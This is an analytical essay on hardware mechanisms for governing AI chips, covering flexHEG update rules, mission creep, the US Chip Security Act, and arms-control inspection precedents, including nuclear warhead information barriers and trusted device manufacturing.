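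Choosing how much computation to guarantee is also hard. A high baseline limits what the signatories can govern, while a very low one gives owners almost no protection. Progress in AI makes any fixed baseline more generous over time. A cluster of 256 H100s, running at 40 per cent efficiency, performs about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years the same cluster could do in a year what once took more than 10^26 operations. If the computation needed only halves every eight months, the cluster would reach that point after a little over three years.

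Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early flexHEG devices but might be possible later. The device would have to verify, without outside help, that its cluster is small and its outside connection is slow.

### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. The simplest way to create one is to ship the enforcing device with a set of rules and no way to force updates. Owners will then install an update only if it gives them more freedom. This avoids having to define "looser", which would be hard for an update that raised the computation limit but added a compulsory safety test.

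A ratchet would protect buyers from intrusive rules that the signatories might add after the sale, such as a requirement to "phone home" (send information back to an authority). It would not stop favouritism, since the signatories could loosen the rules only for their allies.

In return, the signatories could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or add a new enforcement mechanism later. They also could not force owners to fix a security flaw, even one that allowed computation the original rules were supposed to block.

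The approach makes more sense if the rules start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. New chips might then block all workloads above a moderate size, and updates would gradually permit those that seemed safe. The first of these chips could go to data centres that only run approved models. Research would move onto them after a pause.

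Owners could still adopt some stricter rules without being forced to. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices holding advanced models could share them only with devices that have the latest deployment safeguards. An owner who wanted the models would have a reason to update. However, this would not help with work below the original size limit, and such work would become more powerful as methods improved.

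### Rules about future rules

A more precise limit would permanently ban certain kinds of update and leave the signatories free to make others. Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG depended on such a limit. In the design he described in a February 2025 talk, the governing authority could decide which computations the hardware would run, but the owner had to be able to trust the device not to expose or alter its data "regardless of any future updates to its firmware".

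The authority would have to publish its policies, so it could not secretly shut down an owner's work. Some updates could also permanently narrow the range of later policies, which would let governments credibly promise never to restrict certain activities.

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that having each chip check compliance locally would protect privacy, because it would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. But an owner could rely on that privacy only if no later update could add a reporting requirement.

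To provide such a guarantee, the device would need a permanent bottom layer of firmware that checked every proposed rule set and rejected forbidden ones. Engineers would have to use a formal language to write the rules and define terms such as "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". The language would have to be general enough to express useful rules but simple enough for people to work out what those rules could lead to.

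Suppose the bottom layer rejects any rule that makes the device send a message to an authority. The signatories could still force owners to hand over their records by requiring a signed permit for every large training run and having the authority issue permits only to owners who comply. A ban broad enough to prevent this might also prevent ordinary operating licences.

Fairness is just as hard to define. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a technically precise ban on rules that put particular states at a disadvantage. For example, a limit on memory bandwidth might apply to every chip in the world but slow down only the type that one country uses.

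If these definitions worked, they could stop even a unanimous group of states from using the devices for surveillance. But each use that the first designers rule out makes the platform less flexible. Nobody could repair a mistake in the bottom layer, and a permanent ban would still apply in an emergency that the designers had not foreseen.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues concluded in their overview that restricting future updates was "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. They thought it would be very difficult to get the permanent firmware exactly right on the first attempt. Even if restricting updates were possible, the people who set the rules might choose not to limit themselves.

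They also found problems with the promise of complete privacy. Some policy goals cannot be checked on the chip, so owners would have to share at least some information with an authority. Until the tamper protection and the update process had been widely used, nobody could reasonably trust them to be flawless. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned each device and where it was. The memo had claimed that flexHEG would make such measures unnecessary.

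### Proof without forced updates

Petrie and colleagues decided that the best way to keep the spirit of the original vision was to give up enforcement. The device would only prove claims, and updates would be voluntary. The signatories could still publish new checks, but they could not impose rules through the chip or shut the chip down. The owner would always know what the device was proving and could refuse to share the proof.

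This protection lets an owner decline a suspicious update, so nobody has to define a backdoor in a formal language or write a perfect bottom layer. The drawbacks are that the device cannot stop a violation while it is happening, and nobody can force an owner to install a security patch. Other parties could, however, stop accepting proofs from versions with known flaws, which would give honest owners a reason to update.

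The overview also describes a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner voluntarily locks its devices into a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot back out until the period ends. Other parties can check that the commitment is in place. A binding commitment needs hardware that can block forbidden work, but it does not let an outside authority add new rules.

Two rival states could make matching commitments and take turns binding a few more of their devices, so that neither side takes all the risk by going first. They could also agree to renew well before the commitments expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. A longer commitment gives the other side more assurance, but it also keeps a badly chosen rule in force for longer.

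The Institute for Progress (IFP) essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which proposes a three-year research programme, also puts verification first and makes enforcement optional. Its list of essential design features includes updates after deployment, privacy, security and openness to outside audit, but no limits on what new rule sets could contain.

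## Does a programmable platform make mission creep more likely?

If nothing limits future rule sets, a platform installed to enforce one policy could end up enforcing another. Researchers have described this pattern in databases, cameras and identity systems, and usually call it function creep. Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, noted that hundreds of publications a year mentioned function creep but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself.

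Koops's own paper, *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change must be one of kind, not just degree, but look like a modest extension while it is happening. People who would have objected therefore miss their chance, which gives them grounds to contest it afterwards. Koops adds that people also use the term to make an argument. Someone who complains of function creep is claiming that a series of small steps has produced a different sort of system, and is asking for the debate that should have come first.

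By this definition, raising a training limit from 10^26 to 10^27 operations is not mission creep. But suppose a device starts by certifying how many operations went into a model. To catch cheating, the update authority then has the device check where the training data came from, and later whether the data included certain material. Each check follows sensibly from the last, but owners accepted the device as a limit on model size, and it now inspects the content of training data.

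Governments could also reach that result openly, by announcing content checks, publishing their reasons and hearing the owners' objections before voting. The policy might be just as bad, but it would not be mission creep in Koops's sense. Many real cases fall in between, because the change is public but the people it affects have no say in it.

### Why a second use would be cheap

Scholars disagree about what causes mission creep. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, describes a common view that surveillance technology spreads by a logic of its own, and contrasts it with work by Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep partly to the creativity of users. An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, since the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features, but attributes it to politics as well as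 technology. On the last two accounts, programmability alone would not cause creep, because someone still has to want the second use, but it makes that use much easier to add.

A new function in fixed circuitry takes years to reach most of the chips in use, which gives opponents time to organise. Chips already sold keep the terms they were sold under. A forced update removes both protections, because it can reach every installed device within one expiry period and change the conditions on hardware already sold.

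The second reason is access to data. Petrie and Aarne's design already gives the guarantee processor a view of the accelerator's workload. A memory connection that lets the guarantee processor confirm a model's size may also let it read the model. A later classifier could also search stored logs for work that nobody had thought of restricting when the owner did it.

A change of purpose may also be hard to see. A classifier that recognises a forbidden training method is largely a table of numbers. Engineers could replace that classifier with one that also flags, say, speech recognition models, and the device would still report "pass" or "fail" in the same format. Even if the signatories published the whole table, the change might not be obvious. To find it, an auditor would have to test the new classifier on many kinds of work, including kinds unrelated to the stated rule.

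### Consent and public code

Proponents of flexHEG can answer that no single government could make such a change. If several states have to sign each update, a use aimed at one of them needs that state's agreement, or at least has to pass despite its opposition. This requirement protects a signatory with a veto, but companies, small states and private citizens hold no keys, and even rival governments might agree to collect more information about what companies do with their chips. The protection also begins only when states share the keys, so a platform that starts under one government, as in the path Petrie and colleagues sketch, would lack it in its early years.

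The second answer is that the code would be public, so outside experts could check whether an update adds a reporting channel or a new reason to halt the chip. In this respect a platform may be safer than a narrow function in proprietary firmware, where the manufacturer can alter the code and the owner sees only a new version number. Mission creep could be easier to detect on a programmable platform, even if it is also easier to attempt.

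Public code makes mission creep easier to detect only if someone reads the updates. If rules expire every month, reviewers will have at least 12 versions a year to read, and most will be dull. Public code also doesn't show why an authority grants or refuses operating licences.

### Can an owner refuse to prove something?

The third answer is to build a device that only proves claims. Petrie and colleagues argue that such a device would give states no new coercive power, because an owner can decline to make a claim and the chip runs the same either way.

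They are right about physical power, provided the guarantee processor cannot halt the accelerator. But governments and suppliers can coerce an owner without using the chip. A government can fine an owner who refuses to prove something, or close the data centre. A supplier can withhold the next delivery or a valuable status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

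The device also makes such demands more effective. Once it exists, a government that orders companies to prove they have never trained a certain kind of model can insist on a cryptographic proof instead of settling for paperwork and assurances, and can treat anything less as a refusal.

Even without a penalty for silence, owners find it harder to stay silent as more of them volunteer proof. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 data centres are doing something a government dislikes, so they cannot prove that they aren't. If half of the other 900 volunteer proof, 550 stay silent, and 18 per cent of those are doing it. If 95 per cent of the 900 volunteer, only 145 stay silent, and the share rises to 69 per cent. An owner who stays silent on principle would then look guilty without having done anything differently.

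The protection is therefore most useful to a state that other states cannot easily punish. If the United States asked China for a new kind of proof, China could refuse, keep its chips running and accept the suspicion that followed. A cloud company in Malaysia that depends on American chips would find it much harder to refuse, and a company would find it harder still to refuse its own government.

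A binding commitment has the same weakness. If an owner must make one to receive more chips, the commitment is not really voluntary, and an owner who agrees under that pressure cannot withdraw until it expires.

Mission creep is harder to hide on a platform that can verify but not enforce. The authority has to ask for the new proof, so the owner learns that the purpose has changed. If the owner refuses, the authority has to punish the refusal through a law, a court or a contract, where the owner can dispute it, and the data centre keeps working in the meantime. A platform that can enforce could apply the same policy overnight. Petrie and colleagues go too far if they mean that a verification-only device adds nothing to a government's power over owners. But with this design, a government would probably have to pressure owners openly in many cases where it could otherwise have expanded the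 purpose quietly.

Buyers who want protection against mission creep should ask for it in the hardware. If a chip were built without the connection that lets the guarantee processor halt it, an update could not add that ability. Petrie and Aarne note that systems meeting only some of their design goals can still be useful in specific contexts.

### A monitoring tool gets a second job

Narrow mechanisms can also take on new purposes, and the clearest example in AI chips so far is Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent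 smuggling. Less than a year later, Nvidia cited smuggling as its reason for making the tool compulsory abroad.

The change needed no new chip because the software already collected most of the data required for the second purpose. Nvidia, which wrote the software, also controlled the supply of GPUs. This is only a partial case of creep in Koops's sense, since Nvidia announced the change publicly and anyone who read the Reuters exchange could have guessed that it might come. A customer who installed the tool to find overheating chips might still feel that the terms had changed.

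A third use may follow. Martin reports that in the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply worldwide the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers, although the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Remote access rules are about who is using a chip. A tool that reports a chip's location doesn't identify the user, so whoever has to enforce the rules will have a reason to collect more data.

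### What the Chip Security Act would require

American lawmakers are close to giving chip tracking a legal basis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, a report carried by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said the Senate's version would include it and two other chip bills. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's was stalled.

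Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and that the text might appear within days. The Act is therefore likely to pass, but on 4 December it was not yet law and its final wording could still change.

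The version of 28 June 2026 is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026), a Michigan Republican, offered as an addition to the House defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the Secretary of Commerce names.

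Location checks are only one way to comply. The department could instead accept periodic audits at the customer's site or attestations from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. It could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The next stage is broader. The department would have to assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that. Each assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. The Secretary could then require the enhanced mechanisms on exported chips within two years of completing an assessment. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 and each step takes the maximum time allowed, that power could last until about December 2033.

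"Unauthorized use" covers much more than smuggling. It could include a forbidden customer renting time over the internet on a permitted chip in a permitted country. In the second stage, officials can check whether the wrong person is using a chip, rather than whether it has gone to the wrong place, as in the first.

The June text includes a safeguard against interpreting the section as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This removes any duty to impose such a mechanism, but it doesn't clearly remove the power to do so, because the text doesn't prohibit it. An owner challenging a future geofencing rule could argue that Congress plainly meant to exclude it, and might win, but a direct prohibition would leave much less room for dispute.

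The drafts have become less strict in some respects. An amendment from August 2025 required a mechanism that "permits location verification", so audits alone would not have been enough (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal background, compares the May 2025 version with the committee's March 2026 text. The deadline for the first mechanisms had moved from 180 days to a year, and the Secretary was allowed, but no longer required, to impose the enhanced ones. The March text also required companies to report chips that failed to confirm their position, whereas the June text lets the department decide whether to require reports.

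### From a location report to a restriction

A location check could become a restriction on use through a series of steps, most of which would not need a programmable platform.

| Step | Change to the chip | Position in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| The chip answers a landmark's location check | Software or firmware that signs a reply | One of several permitted options |
| Companies report chips that fail to confirm their position | None | Commerce may require it |
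| Commerce records each exported chip's location and current user | None | Commerce may do it |
| The chip slows or stops unless it confirms an approved location | A firmware update, if the firmware can control the chip | Not required, but not clearly forbidden |
| The chip runs only with an operating licence | A licence check | No such requirement |

The second and third steps happen entirely outside the chip, so no hardware design can prevent them. Even a chip that can only sign a location reply can supply data for a register of every customer's equipment. Rehman wants Commerce to keep such a register partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That may be a good idea, but it is a different purpose from catching smugglers, and she proposed it before the register had a legal basis.

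The fourth step depends on where the location function sits. Under another clause in the June text, the section should not be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This keeps costs down, but it also makes the checks likely to run in software or firmware, which the manufacturer can update. Code that already holds a signing key and contacts a trusted server would need only a few additions to halt the chip after several days without a reply. If the function were in a separate circuit with no connection to the chip's controls, the same step would need new hardware.

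Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, wants to reach the last step soon. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he intends to introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip can connect. If Congress debates and passes that bill, the change will have been agreed openly. But owners who accepted location checks as a modest alternative to operating licences may find that the checks were a first step towards those licences.

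Whether any of this counts as creep also depends on how broadly the sponsors describe the original purpose. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". If that is the purpose, stopping a chip is a new function. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power", which would already cover an off-switch. With a purpose that broad, a chip owner would have little basis for objecting that the government had gone beyond it.

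The June text would at least make the steps visible by requiring public consultation and reports to Congress. Each assessment must also estimate the costs of a new method and the security flaws it might introduce. However, the text exempts chips inside the United States, so any new restriction would fall mostly on foreign owners, who cannot vote out the legislators who approve it.

### A fingerprint database and a motorway toll

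The European Union created Eurodac, a shared fingerprint database, in December 2000 to work out which member state should handle a person's asylum claim. It began operating in January 2003 and held the fingerprints of asylum seekers and some other migrants aged 14 or over. The founding regulation allowed no other use of the data.

The European Commission proposed opening the Eurodac database to police in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that having already collected the data was not a good enough reason to use it for something else. Legislators adopted the change in June 2013. From July 2015, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, could compare fingerprints with those in Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, but only after searching certain other databases. A 2024 regulation, effective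 from June 2026, lowered the minimum age to six, added facial images and extended the system's purposes to the wider control of irregular migration.

Each change went openly through the EU's legislative process, so Koops's word "imperceptibly" fits only loosely. Yet someone who gave fingerprints in 2010 to claim asylum had no vote on what the police could do with them in 2015, and no practical way to withdraw them. Because the database, the fingerprints and the matching software already existed, adding police use cost far less than building a police system from nothing.

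Germany, by contrast, tightened the law to prevent mission creep in its motorway toll for lorries. The system, which started in January 2005, uses satellite positioning and roadside cameras to work out what each lorry owes, so it holds information that would be useful to police. In 2003, while the system was still in preparation, a local court allowed investigators to obtain toll data. Parliament then restricted the data to toll purposes and expressly banned anyone from passing it on, using it or seizing it under other laws. A court in Magdeburg applied the ban against prosecutors in 2006.

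The limit made it harder to find a lorry driver who shot at other vehicles on German motorways for several years. Federal police could not search the toll records for him, so they set up their own number-plate readers and arrested him in 2013. The head of the federal police agency then called for access to toll data, but the ban survived that case too. A precisely worded law was enough to prevent a second use, although nothing in the cameras or satellite units blocked it.

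Inspections between states offer a less reassuring example. UNSCOM, the United Nations body that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, operated remote monitoring equipment at Iraqi sites. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's presence and equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. This is much closer to what a government would fear from a foreign guarantee processor in its data centre. A voting rule would not have stopped the eavesdropping, because it bypassed the body that was supposed to control the system.

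None of these cases shows how likely chip mechanisms are to acquire new uses. The published examples probably make mission creep look more common than it is, because researchers are more likely to write about a system that acquired new uses than about one that kept its original purpose. Chips also differ from databases in ways that could make creep harder. Police can search a stored fingerprint without help from the person it belongs to, whereas a new check has to run on a machine in the chip owner's building, and under voluntary updates the owner can decline it. Chip owners are also companies and states with lawyers and political influence, which asylum seekers lack. But creep could happen faster with chips. Eurodac operated for more than 12 years before police gained access, whereas a forced update could give every chip a new function in a few months.

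The cases show that neither technical ease nor a written purpose determines whether mission creep occurs. Eurodac and the German toll both began with narrow purposes, and both held data that police wanted. The toll law banned police requests for the data in advance, in terms a court could apply. The kill-switch clause in the June text of the Chip Security Act is weaker. It states only that Congress is not requiring such a mechanism, and it doesn't cover the register of locations and users.

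## Which design would the inspected parties accept?

Governments often fail to limit their weapons even when a limit would save both sides money and leave neither weaker. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds that governments tend to refuse the inspections that could end this suspicion, because inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also find out how to attack it.

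In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make it a bad bet, which they call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that monitoring must not help the monitor so much that it would rather start a war or an arms race than keep the agreement. If *τ* is the probability that the monitor detects cheating in a given period, an agreement with inspections needs

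*L* ≤ *τ* ≤ *H*

where *L* is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and *H* is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. If *L* is greater than *H*, no inspection scheme will work. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the model implies that the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three groups of arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The same powers failed to limit air forces because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked what it was making. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its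 stocks of war material were. In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Captured tapes of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime, and Iraq went on obstructing inspectors after it suspended the programmes.

Large data centres are probably more like battleships, because they are hard to hide and slow to build, but the work inside them is more like aircraft production. The same racks can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the evidence an inspector would need to distinguish the two is kept alongside model weights, training methods and perhaps military work.

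### How each design changes the trade-off

A simple delay check easily meets the security requirement, since the owner reveals only a signed reply and its timing. It meets the transparency requirement only if the agreement is about where chips are. Two rivals who had agreed to limit training runs would learn almost nothing from it about each other's training.

A programmable platform that only verifies could, in principle, avoid the trade-off. The guarantee processor has access to the owner's secrets but reveals to the other side only whether a claim is true. Coe and Vaynman discuss a human equivalent, a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether the state is complying. They warn that a state may doubt the third party's impartiality or fear that its rival will infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A state may similarly fear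 that a guarantee processor contains a backdoor.

An enforcement mechanism such as an operating licence can fail Coe and Vaynman's security requirement even though it reveals almost nothing. They write mostly about information, but the requirement logically covers anything that improves the monitor's prospects in a conflict. If Chinese data centres ran on chips that needed US licences, the United States could threaten to shut them down in a crisis over Taiwan.

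Forced updates make the problem worse, because the inspected state must judge every rule set the update authority might install later, as well as the current one. A state that can decline updates only has to judge each one when it is offered.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for narrow devices. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments thought the arrangement was good enough.

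### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build a more ambitious device that would confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. A warhead's radiation can identify it, but the full measurements would also help a rival work out how it was made. An information barrier takes these measurements, analyses them internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

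Both sides have to trust the device. The host, which owns the warhead, needs to know that the device will not leak the measurements, and the inspector needs to know that the host has not rigged the result. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

Alexander Glaser, who works on the problem at Princeton, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Russian inspectors saw such a light on a visit to the United States in the early 2000s. According to Glaser's account, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, one of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

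*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews past attempts to build systems for verifying warheads. Some devices test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, so someone has to store the template securely. An American system built for an initiative with Russia used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. After about 30 years of work, no system had satisfied both host and inspector. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics, which had become too complicated to check for hidden switches.

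Their own device is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with two added circuit boards and a standard radiation detector. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s, runs at 1 megahertz and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the entire circuit, so an inspector has an independent reference to compare the chip with. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist. The processor has so little computing power that hiding malicious software on it would be extremely difficult, and the whole program is about 4,000 bytes.

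The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, *M*, with the count in the template, *T*:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

A large total means the object does not match the template. In the experiment, the "genuine" item was a cobalt-60 source and the "fake" was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two sources. They set the pass mark at 100 but said real parties would have to negotiate it.

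This shows that very simple electronics can do the measurement. But the test used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, and no host or inspector had to rely on the result, so it does not show that governments would accept the device. Kütt and Glaser also still had to work out how an inspector would confirm that a particular 6502 was authentic, perhaps with high-resolution X-rays.

### How much of this applies to AI chips

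FlexHEG separates a small, public guarantee processor from a large, secret AI chip for the same reason. However, the guarantee processor cannot be nearly as simple as a 6502. Even if a 6502 could read one byte every clock cycle, it would need about 28 hours to read the 100 gigabytes that a modern network controller can handle in one second.

Old electronics would not suit a location check either, because the reply has to be fast. If the processor took a tenth of a second to sign the landmark's random number, the delay alone would add 10,000 km to the maximum distance. Checking an operating licence is more promising, since a chip that renews its licence every few days can spend minutes on the calculation. Each security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than ten times as many as a 6502. The off-switch therefore comes closest to Kütt and Glaser's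 standard of simplicity, but a rival state would have good reason to refuse it because it can stop the chip.

The setting is also less favourable than in warhead inspection. A warhead inspection takes minutes, in a room where both sides can watch, but a guarantee processor would spend years in the owner's building, so the other side has to trust the casing as well as the circuit. An information barrier also performs only one check, which the parties agree on in advance. Kütt and Glaser were even considering punched cards in place of electronic memory, so that people could see the program. On a programmable platform, the host has to check every update for leaks, and the inspector has to check it for cheating.

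AI is easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because a guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of the work and compare the results, whereas an inspector cannot take a sample of a warhead. Many data centres also belong to companies that already rent computing power to outside customers, so these sites may have fewer secrets to protect than a weapons plant, though a military data centre would be a much harder case.

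### What China and the chip industry object to

At the end of July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that the US government had just agreed to let the company sell in China again. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Chinese officials were concerned about American proposals to put tracking and positioning functions in advanced chips sold abroad. No American law required either function, so China objected before there was a mechanism to inspect.

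Nvidia replied on 5 August with a blog post in English and Chinese. It wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and told American policymakers that adding them would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia was defending its sales in China, but the security point is sound, because an official off-switch gives attackers a valuable target.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main lobby group, objected more broadly. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

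Representative Bill Foster's account casts doubt on the claim of infeasibility. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had reacted to the bill's technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this is one lawmaker's recollection, that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that it did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Even if Foster is right, Nvidia's ability to meet the requirements does not show that its customers would tolerate them.

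Other companies disagree with the association. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which six companies told congressional leaders that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. They expected better verification to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. By the same reasoning, a buyer might accept a location check if the alternative was getting no chips.

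None of these objectors distinguishes between fixed and programmable mechanisms, and the association treats on-chip mechanisms as a single group. Nvidia does seem to distinguish between monitoring a chip and disabling it. It rejected kill switches in August 2025 but has since made its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign cloud companies. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the software would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia may find monitoring easier to accept because it runs the service itself.

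Foster's original plan, which Reuters reported before he introduced a bill, made a similar distinction. One part would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips, and the other, rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. China's complaint, by contrast, included tracking. A verification platform that physically cannot halt the chip might therefore satisfy Nvidia's stated objection without satisfying Beijing.

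These reactions are weak evidence of what inspected parties would accept. Nvidia and the association's members sell chips, and the mechanisms would mostly check their customers. China speaks for chip owners, but it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it has a reason to raise doubts about American ones whatever it believes about backdoors. It was also reacting to a mechanism that the United States would design and control. It might respond differently to one that it had helped design and that also checked American data centres.

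Attitudes may also change quickly. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign agreements with light monitoring as a hedge. Those that had expected the other side to deceive them take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. If this applies to AI, a government that refuses an intrusive device today might accept it after a political shock, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

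### Building a device that rivals could trust

Aarne and Petrie first consider adapting existing security components, which would be quick. They doubt that commercial products would be secure enough, because chip companies rush to market and buyers can rarely judge a product's security. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, and seL4, a small operating system core, are better starting points because outsiders can already examine them.

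A published design can still contain a subtle, deliberate weakness. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards in this way. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that suspicious states design the device together from scratch and make each other justify every choice. They think this matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers can prove mathematically that some software is correct but have no comparable method for physical enclosures.

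Rival blocs that cannot work together could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would act only if their outputs matched, so a backdoor in one processor would achieve nothing alone. The processors could sit inside two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the overhead from 5 per cent of the cost to 10 per cent, for example.

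In their example, the device locks down if the outputs differ. This seems to give each bloc an off-switch, since either bloc could build its processor to give a different output when it receives a secret signal. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent this, but only if both blocs trusted the third processor's maker. On a device that only verifies, mismatched outputs would do less harm, because they would invalidate a proof but leave the chip running.

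Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Even a trusted design is only useful if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc stay on site, and that finished processors go to randomly chosen testing centres. Customers would receive a random assortment of devices, so a state that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. These measures would put inspectors in chip factories, which hold fewer of the inspected state's military secrets than its data centres. But the chipmaker would have to let foreign officials watch its production lines, and some inspections of data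 centres would still be necessary.

Inspectors would also take about one finished device in every 1,000 for more drastic tests. They would try to break in to see whether it disables itself, and image the chip in detail to compare it with the design. If they sample a fraction *p* of all devices and someone has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

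1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Sampling 1 in 1,000 devices gives a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mistakenly describe the formula for this as the chance that none is sampled, but they then interpret the 63 per cent correctly.

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
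| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

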